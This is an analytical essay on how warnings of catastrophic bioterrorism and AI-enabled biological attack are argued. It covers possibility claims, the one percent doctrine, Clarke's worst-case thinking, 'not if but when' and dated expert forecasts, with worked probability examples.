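# Worst-case and possibility-based reasoning in warnings of catastrophic bioterrorism and AI-enabled biological attack

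## Biological attacks and the ways of arguing about them

Bioterrorism is the deliberate use of disease-causing organisms or toxins to do harm, by someone who is not acting for a state. Catastrophic bioterrorism causes mass casualties, for which writers set thresholds ranging from ten thousand to a hundred thousand deaths. No non-state group has come near either figure. Warnings of such an attack therefore concern an unprecedented event, and the people who issue them argue in different ways. Some give a probability and a date, or a measurement that should trigger a response. Others consider the outcome so bad that showing it could happen is enough to justify a response.

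### From the 1990s to AI

Fear of bioterrorism took hold in the 1990s. At the end of the Cold War few people in Washington connected terrorists with biological weapons, but by the end of Bill Clinton's presidency the connection was "received knowledge", according to *Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006), a history based on government documents and interviews with nine participants. Clinton said that the thought of a biological attack "keeps me awake at night". *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2000) traced part of his administration's alarm to *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about an attack on New York that had reached the top of his reading list. His defense secretary, William Cohen, insisted that such an attack was a matter of when, not if. *Secret Agents* (Drexler, 2002) recounts that in November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on a Sunday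 talk show and said that the same amount of anthrax would kill half of Washington. The alarm had little historical record behind it. Wright cites a study of 269 claims of biological agent use worldwide in the twentieth century. Only 27 were substantiated cases involving a terrorist organisation, and five of those involved use or attempted use. Only one of the five hurt anybody. In that case, a cult in Oregon contaminated salad bars in 1984 and made 751 people ill, none of whom died.

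A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, letters containing anthrax reached American journalists and members of Congress. They killed five people and sickened 17 others. Many people thought foreign terrorists had sent them, but the US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a government biological weapons researcher, had acted alone. Within four years of the letters, Congress had appropriated almost $30 billion to counter bioterrorism "in the absence of virtually any threat analysis", according to Leitenberg (2005) in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*.

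Since 2023 the same fear has extended to AI, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers worry that a model could give a beginner guidance that once took years of training to acquire. In CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen describes the alarm after 2001 as largely hype, but he thinks that AI and synthetic biology may now lower the barriers that defeated earlier groups. In October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat (EconoTimes, *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, 2026). The British government has also put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, which, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, is meant to speed up medical research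 and ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.

The usual word for the help that worries these people is *uplift*, meaning the increase in a person's ability to do a task with an AI system, compared with what the same person could do with other resources such as the internet. A chatbot that repeats what any library book explains gives its user almost no uplift, even if the explanation looks alarming. Organisations define the word differently. RAND, a US research institute, uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help given to bad actors with harmful real-world tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvements between one model version and the next. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which collected these definitions, calls them contradictory.

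Measurements of the uplift from AI also differ between computer and laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, some with several AI models and some with the internet alone. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which it describes as the largest public randomised trial on the subject. According to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the novices with AI did not complete significantly more of the laboratory tasks, although they made modest gains on the intermediate steps. Both studies used models from 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. Even a perfect measurement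 of uplift would not give the probability of an attack, which also depends on how many people want to carry one out, how many of them try, and what stops them.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and possibility

Suppose a traveller is deciding whether to insure her suitcase. If she flies with an old airline that publishes its figures, she can look up how many bags it loses, say six in every thousand, and work out whether the insurance is worth the price. She faces a *risk* in the strict sense, a danger whose probability she knows. If she flies with an airline that opened last week, with a baggage system nobody has run before, she faces *deep uncertainty*, meaning that nobody can give her a well-grounded probability. She may have hints, such as how other new airlines did in their first month, but two sensible people could read those hints very differently.

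Now a friend tells her that the suitcase could get lost. This is true of any flight on either airline, so it doesn't help her decide. A statement of *possibility* is the weakest claim one can make about a harm. It is true whether the probability is one in two or one in a billion, and it stays true when nobody knows which.

The probability of a biological attack is mostly a matter of deep uncertainty, though the past gives some hints. According to Wright, nobody in the United States died from an act of bioterrorism between 1900 and February 2001. If the annual hazard (the probability of a fatal attack in a given year) was constant over that century at 1 in 100, the chance of a hundred years without a fatal attack was about 37 percent (0.99 to the power of 100). If it was 1 in 10,000, the chance was about 99 percent. The absence of fatal attacks therefore favours the lower figure, but by less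 than three to one, which is weak evidence for choosing between two hazards that differ a hundredfold. The calculation also assumes a constant hazard, which people who warn about AI deny.

### Seven warnings about one attack

Suppose that a small group might release a disease in a port city and kill 10,000 people. The city council is considering a programme of detection and treatment that would cost $20 million a year and would halve the deaths. Seven advisers all urge the council to pay for it, and each argues in a different way. (The city and all its figures are invented.)

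| Form of argument | What the advice rests on | The adviser's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility-based argument | The outcome could happen | "A small group could kill 10,000 of our people. We must fund the programme." |
| Undated prediction | The event will happen, with no time limit | "This attack is a matter of when, not if. We must fund the programme." |
| Dated forecast | A defined event has a stated chance of happening by a stated date | "There is a 1 percent chance of this attack in the next ten years. That is too high to leave the city undefended." |
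| Ranking by consequence | The threat would do more harm than others | "Nothing else on our list would kill so many. This comes first." |
| Expected loss | Probability multiplied by loss, summed over the outcomes | "The attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and would cost us $100 billion. The programme saves more than it costs." |
| Worst-case rule | The best option is the one whose worst outcome is least bad | "At worst we lose 10,000 people without the programme and 5,000 with it. Fund it." |
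| Capability trigger | Somebody has measured a stated ability | "Tests show that an AI system now lets untrained people do a trained biologist's work. We agreed to fund the programme if that happened." |

All seven have counterparts in real policy. The best-known is probably the one percent doctrine, which the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney. Under it, officials would respond to a one percent chance of terrorists getting such weapons as if it were a certainty. Forecasters now publish dated probabilities of biological attacks, and AI companies have written capability triggers into their safety policies as if-then commitments to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated ability.

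### Would the advice change if the attack were a hundred times less likely?

This question separates advisers who are using probability from those who aren't. The factor of a hundred is a convention, but a reasonable one, because the historical record is barely enough to distinguish hazards that far apart, and an adviser could easily be wrong by that much.

The expected-loss adviser's reasoning is the easiest to check. She values the loss at $100 billion, or $10 million for each of 10,000 deaths. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is $100 million a year. The programme would prevent half of that, so she recommends spending $20 million to save $50 million. If the attack is a hundred times less likely, the saving falls to $500,000 a year, far below the cost, and she advises against the programme. Her advice changes at the break-even probability of 1 in 2,500 a year.

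The adviser with the dated forecast may or may not pass this test. His 1 percent over ten years is about the same hazard as hers, and dividing it by a hundred gives 0.01 percent. Whether that is still too high depends on what level of danger is worth paying to reduce, which the forecast alone can't settle. If he has such a level in mind, his advice can change. If he would have called any number too high, the forecast had no effect on his advice.

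The adviser who argues from possibility does not change his advice, because the attack could still happen. Neither does the adviser who ranks by consequence, because 10,000 deaths is still the largest figure on his list. Ranking by consequence can go badly wrong even when the estimates stay the same. A hazard that kills 500 people every second year kills an average of 250 people a year in the city, compared with 10 a year for the attack at 1 in 1,000, but he would still rank it below the attack. The undated prediction "when, not if" is equally true whether the chance of attack is a constant 1 in 1,000 a year, which makes the average wait a thousand years, or a hundredth of that, which makes it a hundred thousand.

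The worst-case rule also gives the same answer after the change, provided that the attack stays on the list of outcomes. But people who apply the rule hardly ever list everything. They leave out the asteroid and keep the outcomes they consider credible, so an attack that became a hundred times less likely might drop off the list. Probability can therefore affect the answer through the choice of outcomes, and one has to ask the adviser how he drew up his list.

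I find the capability trigger the hardest to classify, or rather, it can't be classified from the warning alone.

A lower estimate of the chance of an attack would not change the test results, so it would not directly change the advice. Yet the warning, unlike the argument from possibility, is open to evidence, because the tests could have come back negative. If the council chose its trigger because it reckoned that the ability would push the chance of an attack past the break-even point, then a lower estimate should move the trigger. If it chose the trigger because nobody could exclude the danger, its argument is based on possibility, even though it uses a measurement. Real cases can look like a mixture of the two. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with an advisory panel from 30 countries, several major developers released models with extra safeguards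 in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop weapons. The developers ran tests, but the reason reported for the safeguards is a possibility they could not exclude.

An adviser whose advice survives the hundredfold cut in probability has not necessarily ignored probability, because a cheap measure can be worth having against a very unlikely harm. If the city's programme cost $200,000 a year instead of $20 million, its break-even probability would be 1 in 250,000, and the expected-loss adviser would still say yes after the cut. It is therefore worth asking such an adviser at what probability they would change their mind. Someone who can name a figure, however small, is using probability.

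An adviser can answer the question without knowing how likely an attack is, even if deep uncertainty leaves no probability to divide by a hundred. She only has to say what she would do if she learned that the attack was much less likely than she had supposed. Some people will reply that their advice should stay the same, and that position has serious defences, particularly from those who favour precaution against irreversible harms.

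An argument that fails the test can still have a true conclusion. If the true hazard is 1 in 1,000 a year, the council should fund the programme, even if the only adviser it heard was the one who said the attack could happen. Something similar happened in 2001. After the anthrax letters, Drexler wrote that the "not if, but when" predictions "came true sooner than most had expected". An attack had come, but it killed five people, whereas Cohen had talked of half of Washington. A prediction with no date or scale would have fitted either outcome.

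An adviser can pass the test and still be wrong, either. The expected-loss adviser may have guessed her 1 in 1,000, and low estimates can be as careless as high ones. Bergen quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in a 1962 preface to a book about Pearl Harbor that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". That is a good reason to distrust an adviser who puts the hazard at 1 in 100,000 merely because no such attack has happened yet.

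## The one percent doctrine and arguments from what is possible

Schelling worried about planners who give too little weight to a danger they have never met. In November 2001 Vice President Cheney proposed giving such a danger full weight, if Suskind has reported him correctly. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, was briefing Cheney and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, in the White House Situation Room. He told them that Osama bin Laden had talked with nuclear scientists from Pakistan around a campfire in Kandahar a few weeks before 11 September. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher who retold the story in the London Review of Books in 2008, identifies one of the scientists as Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a former chairman of Pakistan's atomic energy commission. Mahmood had helped to found a group that, according to a Libyan informant, had once offered Libya help with nuclear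 weapons. Cheney's advisers did not know whether the group had made al-Qaeda the same offer.

Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine* describes Cheney's reaction in a passage that Suskind read aloud in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. Cheney told the others that if there was a one percent chance that the Pakistanis were helping al-Qaeda make a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...". He dismissed analysis and "a preponderance of evidence" as irrelevant.

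Everyone who quotes the remark takes it from Suskind. In Democracy Now!'s *The One Percent Doctrine*, he said he had more than a hundred sources across the government, but he would not discuss who they were. Some writers are therefore careful, such as Evans (2012), who writes in *Nightmare Scenario* that Cheney "is said to have advocated" the doctrine. In public, Cheney went only as far as telling a television interviewer that part of his job was "to think about the unthinkable" (Los Angeles Times, 2006), which is consistent with Suskind's account but does not confirm it.

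The wording also varies between printed versions. Petzold (2006), in *Summer Reading*, has "in our response" where Suskind read "in terms of our response", which doesn't change the meaning. The reviews in the South China Morning Post and Commonweal end the sentence at "certainty", so Cheney seems to mistake a small chance for a fact. In the full sentence, he leaves the estimate at one percent and changes only what officials do about it.

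A larger change is to the event that is given a one percent chance. In Cheney's sentence, the event is that scientists are helping al-Qaeda. In Suskind's own summary on the same page, which Consortium News quotes, it is terrorists getting "a weapon of mass destruction". In a book review summarised in The Week's *The One Percent Doctrine*, it is terrorists being ready to use such weapons against the United States. Each of these events is less likely than the one before. Suppose that the chance of help is one percent, that help would produce a working weapon one time in ten, and that al-Qaeda would then explode the weapon in a city half the time. The chance of an explosion in a city is then 1 in 2,000.

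### From a nuclear weapon to germs and Iraq

The phrase "weapon of mass destruction" covers chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones, so Suskind's summary extended the doctrine to all three. According to Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine*, the government had credible reports after the September 11 attacks that al-Qaeda might be on its way to turning anthrax into a weapon.

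A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2006) explains that, under the doctrine, if there was a one percent chance that Saddam Hussein would develop a nuclear weapon and hand it to terrorists, the United States had to make sure that he never did. Waldron also applies the doctrine to the chance that Iraq could "weaponise chemical or biological agents" for release in a crowded Western city. He points out that few people who thought Iraq might have such weapons would have put the chance as low as one percent, and many would have said one in three or one in five. The doctrine calls for the same response at any of these probabilities.

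The government argued along similar lines in public. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, quote the National Security Strategy of September 2002: "The greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction". They compare this reasoning to the precautionary principle in environmental law, under which a lack of proof is no excuse for doing nothing about a grave danger. They also describe how the Bush and Blair governments shifted the burden of proof. At first the United States and the UN Security Council had to find evidence of Iraqi weapons, but by early 2003 Saddam had to show that he had none.

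In 2006 Cheney still defended the war. The Nation's *Cheney, 9/11 and the Truth about Iraq* reports that he acknowledged inspectors had found no stockpiles, but argued that Iraq had the capability to make biological weapons and had made them before. He had shifted from claiming that Iraq had the weapons to claiming that it could make them, which no search of Iraq was likely to disprove.

The doctrine probably explains how officials justified the war better than why they wanted it. Suskind himself says Bush's National Security Council discussed how to overthrow Saddam at its first meeting, in January 2001, ten months before the briefing about the campfire. Waldron thinks some officials wanted to make an example of a defiant regime and talked about weapons because the public would accept that reason more easily.

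### From one percent to certainty

Written out in full, the reasoning has five steps.

1. There is at least a one percent chance that the scientists are helping al-Qaeda.
2. If they are, a catastrophe may follow.
3. If officials were certain of the help, they ought to take drastic action.
4. When something that may lead to a catastrophe has at least a one percent chance of being true, officials ought to respond as if they were certain of it.
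5. Officials therefore ought to take drastic action now.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The weak premise is step 4. Drastic action brings about the same harm and expense whether or not the scientists are helping, but it only does good if they are. Going from certainty to a one percent chance therefore removes 99 percent of the expected benefit without reducing the harm or expense. Cheney gave no reason for responding the same way in both cases.

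Defenders can read him as making a loose claim about expected loss, that one percent of an enormous loss is still large. If a bomb would kill 200,000 people, a one percent chance of it amounts on average to 2,000 deaths, which a government ought to do a great deal to prevent. But that argument justifies only the response one would make to 2,000 deaths. It supports the same response at one percent as at certainty only when the response has small enough downsides, or the catastrophe is large enough, for action to be worthwhile at one percent. Pressing Pakistan to question its scientists would meet that condition, but a war expected to kill tens of thousands would not, at least on these figures.

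Cheney's doctrine can also be read literally, so that every threat with at least a one percent chance gets the same response, whether the chance is one percent or 90. This reading still passes the test of making the danger a hundred times less likely, because a one percent chance would become 0.01 percent, which is below the threshold. But somebody would have to work out which threats met the threshold, and Cheney had just told his colleagues that analysis was not the point. *Washington Monthly* argued that nearly anything has a one percent chance of happening, so officials who use that threshold can act whenever they like. The administration did not act on every such threat, so it must have been choosing targets on some other basis. *The Value of an Analytic Imagination*, a 2012 Soufan Center briefing, objects that if the "one percent" figure rests on conjecture, the true probability could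 be anything from zero to 100 percent.

Suskind understood Cheney in this stronger sense. In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, he said that the doctrine made "mere suspicion" the standard for action. The expected-loss reading is more reasonable, and Cheney's reported talk of low-probability, high-impact events gives it some support, but it is hard to reconcile with his dismissal of evidence.

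The mathematician John Allen Paulos (2006), in *Who's Counting*, showed that a chance below one percent can justify action and that a higher chance may not. He points out that people routinely take vaccines against diseases they have much less than a one percent chance of catching, and they are right to, because a vaccine is cheap and the disease may be terrible. He also imagines a doctor who follows Cheney and sees a woman with a sore throat and months of fatigue. The doctor puts the chance of cancer at one percent or more and orders chemotherapy at once, on the grounds that tests would take too long. This is absurd partly because chemotherapy harms people who don't have cancer, and partly because the doctor could have run the tests, and Cheney's sentence likewise leaves out the option of finding out more first.

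### A hundred suspects

A government always has more than one suspicion. Waldron applies the rule to a case in Suskind's book, in which American agencies suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding messages in the pixels of digital photographs, including the coordinates of landmarks such as Grand Central Station in New York. The suspicion was improbable, but the doctrine did not require officials to ask how improbable. Soldiers filled Grand Central at various times in 2003, and the public threat level repeatedly rose from yellow to orange. The suspicion turned out to be almost entirely unfounded. Waldron compares the security agencies to the mathematician John Nash, who during his illness saw hidden patterns in magazines and had no way to decide which mattered. The agencies "had to race off in every direction at once".

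He also applies Cheney's rule to torture. Many people who oppose torture make an exception for a prisoner who certainly knows where a ticking nuclear bomb is. Anyone who accepts both that exception and Cheney's rule has to allow torture when there is a one percent chance that the bomb exists and the prisoner knows where it is.

Invented figures can illustrate the harm from the false alarms. Suppose an intelligence agency suspects 100 laboratories of making a biological weapon, and exactly one of them is. The agency can't tell which, so each has a one percent chance of being the real one. Left alone, the real programme has a one in ten chance of leading to an attack that kills 10,000 people, or 1,000 deaths on average. A raid on any laboratory would stop a weapons programme there, but it would also kill 20 bystanders.

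An official who treats each suspicion as a certainty raids all 100. One raid succeeds and 99 are false alarms. Together, the raids kill 2,000 people and save 1,000. A more patient official sends inspectors first and raids only the places they accuse. The inspectors recognise the real programme nine times out of ten and wrongly accuse one innocent laboratory in ten.

| Policy | Laboratories raided | False alarms | Deaths from raids | Average deaths from an attack | Total |
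|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all 100 alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Raid all 100 | 100 | 99 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Inspect, then raid those accused | About 11 | About 10 | About 220 | 100 | About 320 |

Raiding every laboratory is worse than doing nothing, and inspecting first is much better than either. A laboratory that fails inspection has only about an 8 percent chance of being the real one, but raiding it is still worthwhile. The patient official gathers the evidence that is easy to get and then acts without waiting for proof.

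Different figures would favour Cheney. If the real programme would kill more than about 18,000 people on average, raiding all 100 laboratories would lead to fewer expected deaths than relying on inspectors, who miss the programme one time in ten. A defender of the doctrine could say that Cheney had such weapons in mind. But the argument then depends on the size of the loss, and the answer changes back if the response kills more people. At 1,000 deaths for each laboratory, raiding them all would kill 100,000. Waldron puts the deaths that followed the invasion of Iraq at tens or hundreds of thousands, and adds that the occupation left the United States unable to use its army under the doctrine anywhere else. Stern and Wiener note more generally that a policy designed to miss fewer real threats will usually act on more imaginary ones, and that action can also create new dangers.

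### Clarke's defence of thinking about the possible

The American sociologist Lee Clarke defends an approach that superficially resembles Cheney's doctrine. In *Worst Cases*, Clarke (2005) argues for more worst-case thinking, which "emphasizes consequences over probabilities". He calls this possibilistic thinking, and he has a good reason for it.

Probabilities usually come from counting past events. A large country has so many road deaths that next year's total will be close to this year's, and an average gives a planner most of the information he needs. Large disasters are too few and too different from each other for this method to work. Clarke asks, in a passage that the blog Idiolect reproduces, "How could we talk about a normal distribution of extreme events?" Biological terrorism illustrates his point. In Wright's twentieth-century record, the average number of deaths per attack is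 zero, but nobody would plan on the next attack killing no one. With such a record, a planner who insists on frequencies will end up with either no estimate or a falsely reassuring one.

Clarke's 2008 article *Possibilistic Thinking* proposes a complement to probabilistic thinking that highlights consequences "while not ignoring their likelihood of occurrence". In University of Chicago Press' *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he gives the example of airline passengers, who know that a crash is extremely unlikely but also know what happens if a plane gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet. He thinks it reasonable to worry about both. According to London Review of Books' *Short Cuts*, Clarke also suspects that officials use low probabilities as an excuse not to prepare.

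Clarke also tries to discipline the imagination. *Worst Case Disasters of the Past* uses cases such as the 1977 collision of two airliners on Tenerife, which killed 583 people, to argue for counterfactuals, which means asking which small change would have prevented a disaster or made it worse. Perhaps a dozen things had to go wrong on Tenerife, and the disaster would not have happened if any one of them had gone right. Unlike Cheney's doctrine, this kind of reasoning requires people to explain each step by which a catastrophe would come about.

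Clarke also recommends much milder measures than Cheney's. He thinks central command fails in disasters, so he would give resources to neighbourhoods and workplaces, and count schoolteachers and undertakers as critical infrastructure. These preparations are useful in a flood, an epidemic or an attack, and they do not risk bombing people over a threat that turns out not to exist.

Clarke's life insurance example works against his argument. He says that a person who buys life insurance is betting on an unlikely death, and that nobody calls this irrational. But insurers calculate the chance of death from large numbers of past deaths, and a sensible customer refuses a policy that costs too much for the risk. People who buy life insurance therefore weigh the consequences together with reliable probabilities. Clarke's argument is needed for dangers that insurers could not price this way.

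### Which objections reach Clarke

The sociologist Frank Furedi and the security technologist Bruce Schneier both attack possibilistic thinking, and Furedi attacks Clarke by name. Much of their criticism applies to Cheney but not to Clarke.

In his 2010 essay *Worst-Case Thinking*, Schneier criticizes imagining the worst outcome "and then acting as if it were a certainty". This is almost exactly Cheney's doctrine, but Clarke doesn't recommend it. Schneier objects that people who think this way count only half of the costs and benefits, because they consider the danger and ignore the effects of the response. The objection is decisive against a rule that fixes the response in advance, but it applies to Clarke only if he forgets to imagine the worst that the response could lead to. An official who thought about invading Iraq the way Clarke thinks about hurricanes would have considered how an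 occupation might go wrong.

Schneier also objects that worst-case thinkers make their opponents prove that a nightmare is impossible. The American and British governments demanded much the same of Saddam. Clarke asks for better preparation without demanding such proof. In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, Furedi notes that Clarke endorses the precautionary principle, but in the passage he quotes, Clarke recommends it for a modest purpose, getting policymakers to think about unexpected interactions and unintended consequences.

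Clarke has a harder time answering Schneier's point that worst-case thinking supports any position and its opposite. A plane may crash if flights continue through volcanic ash, but an organ may arrive too late for a transplant patient if they stop. Both are possible, so possibility can't determine whether to fly. A city that can afford to prepare for an epidemic or an earthquake, but not both, faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Clarke would say that he has not ignored likelihood, but he has also said that large disasters have no meaningful distribution, and he needs some estimate of likelihood to choose. A rough ranking might be enough, since a planner can reasonably think one disaster more likely than another without having frequencies for either. That rescues Clarke's position by making it more probabilistic than it sounds. Schneier faced an objection too, from a reader who replied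 that a made-up distribution is worse than admitting ignorance and gave as an example the models that banks used to price mortgage derivatives before the financial crisis.

Schneier and Furedi both accuse worst-case thinkers of turning ignorance into a reason for action, and both quote Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, who told reporters in 2002 that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Rumsfeld was half right, because a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of absence if it was unlikely to find anything, but good evidence if it was thorough. Even a useless search can't raise the probability of a threat, so officials are mistaken when they cite a lack of evidence as a sign of a hidden one. Clarke instead infers from ignorance that planners should prepare for a wider range of disasters, not that any particular one is on its way.

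Furedi's main charge is that people who ask what could possibly go wrong soon treat it as likely. He argues that this leads to fatalism and to policy based on intuition. Clarke doesn't seem fatalistic, since he wants to train undertakers for epidemics. Furedi also opens his article with two warnings of biological attack from late 2008 and treats both as examples of the same "precautionary logic". But in one of them, a panel that reported to Congress said an attack was likely by 2013, which was a claim about likelihood that could turn out false. Still, people do come to treat possible events as likely, and Clarke can't stop his readers from doing so by being careful himself.

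### Scenarios that people mistake for forecasts

Brian Jenkins, who has studied terrorism at RAND for decades, suggested in the early 1980s that terrorists might fly hijacked airliners into large buildings. In RAND's *Can We Predict Where Terrorists Will Strike Next?* (2017), he denies that this was prescience. Hijackers had threatened in 1972 to crash a plane into the nuclear facilities at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and he repeated the idea over the years "only as a possibility". He writes that analysts who try to think like terrorists can prevent failures of imagination, but that "possibilities are often misread as forecasts".

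His scenario had no date, target or probability and was one of a great many, although after September 2001 it looked like a forecast that officials had ignored. Jenkins recalls that analysts worried for years about terrorists using surface-to-air missiles, which they have rarely done, and overlooked how the internet would help terrorists recruit. The airliner scenario could have justified a cheap precaution, such as stronger cockpit doors, but it gave officials no reason to expect an attack in 2001.

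From 1970 to 2001 the death toll of the worst terrorist attacks grew about tenfold every 10 to 15 years. The September 11 attacks encouraged many analysts to presume that this growth would continue, to tens or hundreds of thousands of dead in a single attack. Only biological or nuclear weapons could kill on that scale, so the analysts came to presume that terrorists would use them. The trend stopped, and by 2017, Jenkins wrote, terrorists had seldom used chemical or biological weapons, "and then not very effectively". Even so, many people were still arguing that it was a matter of not if, but when.

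## "Not if but when" and forecasts with dates

Jenkins was still hearing "not if but when" in 2017, when the phrase was about twenty years old. William Cohen had used it as Clinton's defense secretary. Clinton expected an attack on an American city within five years, according to OODA Loop's *Bioterrorism*, a digest of a newspaper story from about the autumn of 1999 headlined "It's Only a Question of Time". Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, quotes and criticizes several later warnings. In April 2002 Colonel Jim Davis, deputy director of the US Air Force's Counterproliferation Center, wrote that the likelihood of a biological attack on the country "continues to rise". In January 2005 Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader, spoke of "an inevitable bio-terror attack" in the next ten years. Tara O'Toole, who ran a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh,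 said the same year that "the age of Bioterror is now".

Only Clinton and Frist gave a deadline. Cohen's forecast can never be proved wrong, because an attack could still come after another fifty quiet years. Davis's claim of rising likelihood is nearly as hard to test, since it would be true even if the chance rose only from one in a million to two in a million. But Davis also wrote that more countries had biological weapons programmes than at any other time, which could be checked. American officials put the number at thirteen in 2001 but had cut their estimate to about six by 2008, and Leitenberg thinks the real number had probably stayed roughly the same throughout.

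### What the phrase leaves open

Let h be the annual hazard, and suppose that it stays the same every year. The chance of getting through one year without an attack is then 1 − h. The chance of getting through t years in a row is (1 − h)^t, and the chance of at least one attack in that time is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − h)^t

If the chance of an attack each year, h, is constant and above zero, the chance of no attack in t years is (1 − h)^t, which approaches zero as t grows. An attack therefore becomes almost certain eventually, so "not if but when" holds for any such h, and the size of h affects only how long the wait is likely to be.

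| Annual hazard | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 100 years | Years until the chance reaches 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent | 693 |
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 63 percent | 69 |
| 5 percent | 40 percent | 99 percent | 14 |

If a country faces a 0.1 percent chance of attack each year, the chance of at least one attack takes about 693 years to reach 50 percent. At 5 percent a year, it takes 14 years.

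"Not if but when" rules out the possibility that an attack never comes, though the speaker probably doesn't have this in mind. An attack may never come if the hazard falls quickly enough. For example, if the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and drops by a twentieth of its value each year, as vaccines and detection improve, the chance of an attack ever happening is only about 18 percent. The phrase is therefore a strong claim about the distant future, but it gives almost no information about the next ten years, the period officials budget for. People who expect new technology to make attacks easier think that the hazard is rising instead. A rising hazard would shorten the wait by an amount that depends on where the hazard starts and how fast it climbs.

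### The call to prepare

A defender of the phrase will say that this arithmetic misses the point. A fire chief who tells a theatre owner that a fire is a matter of when, not if, wants him to buy extinguishers and isn't making a forecast that should be scored. Officials who said the same of bioterrorism were trying to overcome complacency. Donna Shalala, Clinton's health secretary, wrote in this spirit in *Bioterrorism* (1999), an article on how prepared the country was. She began with *The Cobra Event*, the thriller that had alarmed Clinton, and used it to ask how to contain such a threat, a question worth asking even if nobody knows when an attack will come.

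The defence is partly fair. A government has to stock medicines and train doctors before an attack, and it may never have a good estimate of the probability. But the fire chief knows roughly how often theatres burn and what an extinguisher costs. "When, not if" would justify spending a million dollars as readily as the $57 billion that, by Leitenberg's count, the US government authorised for biodefence after 2001. It also leaves out which attack to prepare for, though letters that kill five people and a cloud that kills half of Washington need quite different defences.

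Even as a slogan, "not if but when" has critics, who disagree about its effect. Mauroni (2014), who directed the Air Force centre where Davis had been deputy, thought the American government was neglecting bioterrorism by folding it into its work on natural disease. In *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism*, he wanted officials to stop saying that an attack would happen "within the next five years", because such statements "aren't resulting in increased resources or attention". Leitenberg believes the warnings worked too well, and built up a bureaucracy and a contracting industry that now depend on them.

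Leitenberg also points out that al-Qaeda was listening to the American warnings. In a message of April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, told his deputy that they had become aware of biological weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them". Leitenberg concludes that American alarm provoked al-Qaeda's interest and would bear much of the blame for any future attack. One message is weak evidence for that conclusion, and al-Qaeda's efforts came to nothing. Still, anyone who defends "not if but when" by its effects has to count the interest it may have provoked in al-Qaeda.

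### Eighty-five experts in 2005

A forecast with a date and a number is easier to check. In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and his staff asked 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security to estimate the probabilities of several kinds of attack, and 85 replied. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024), written for the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, reprints the questions and reanalyses the answers.

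Lugar asked experts for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" in the next five years and in the next ten. The median answers were 10 percent and 20 percent. A constant risk of about 2 percent a year would give 10 percent over five years and 19 percent over ten, close to both medians, and an even chance of an attack within 33 years. The means were higher, at 19.7 and 32.6 percent, because a minority of the experts gave very high answers. Answers ranged from 0 to 89 percent for five years and from 0 to 100 percent for ten.

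Lugar's report grouped the answers in bands of ten points, and among the high answers an unusual number fell between 50 and 59 percent. In the five-year forecast, seven experts were in that band, three in the band below and one in the band above. In the ten-year forecast, the numbers were eleven, seven and three. Similar clusters appeared for the other weapons, and Booker and colleagues infer that many experts answered exactly 50. Some may have thought an attack as likely as not, but people also say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. If some experts did that here, the means mix real estimates with answers that only express ignorance, and the median is the safer figure to quote.

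The wording causes more trouble. Lugar put no number on "major" or "numerous", so experts who agreed on every fact could still give very different answers. An expert who thought the five deaths of 2001 were enough had seen one such attack in the previous four years and could reasonably have given a high probability, while one who was thinking of thousands of deaths had never seen one.

Lugar's report also put the combined risk of an attack with any weapon of mass destruction as high as 50 percent over five years and 70 percent over ten. Booker and colleagues say that no combination of the averages or medians produces these figures, but one comes close. If the four kinds of attack in the survey (nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological) are independent, the chance that none happens in five years is the product of the chances that each doesn't happen. With the median answers, that is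 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75, or about 52 percent, which leaves 48 percent for at least one attack. The same calculation for ten years gives 67 percent. Lugar's staff may have done this and rounded up.

If so, the largest share of the 50 percent came from the dirty bomb, an explosive that scatters radioactive material. Lugar asked only whether such an attack would affect a major portion of a city, and did not mention deaths. Anyone who quoted the 50 percent as the chance of a mass killing misinterpreted it.

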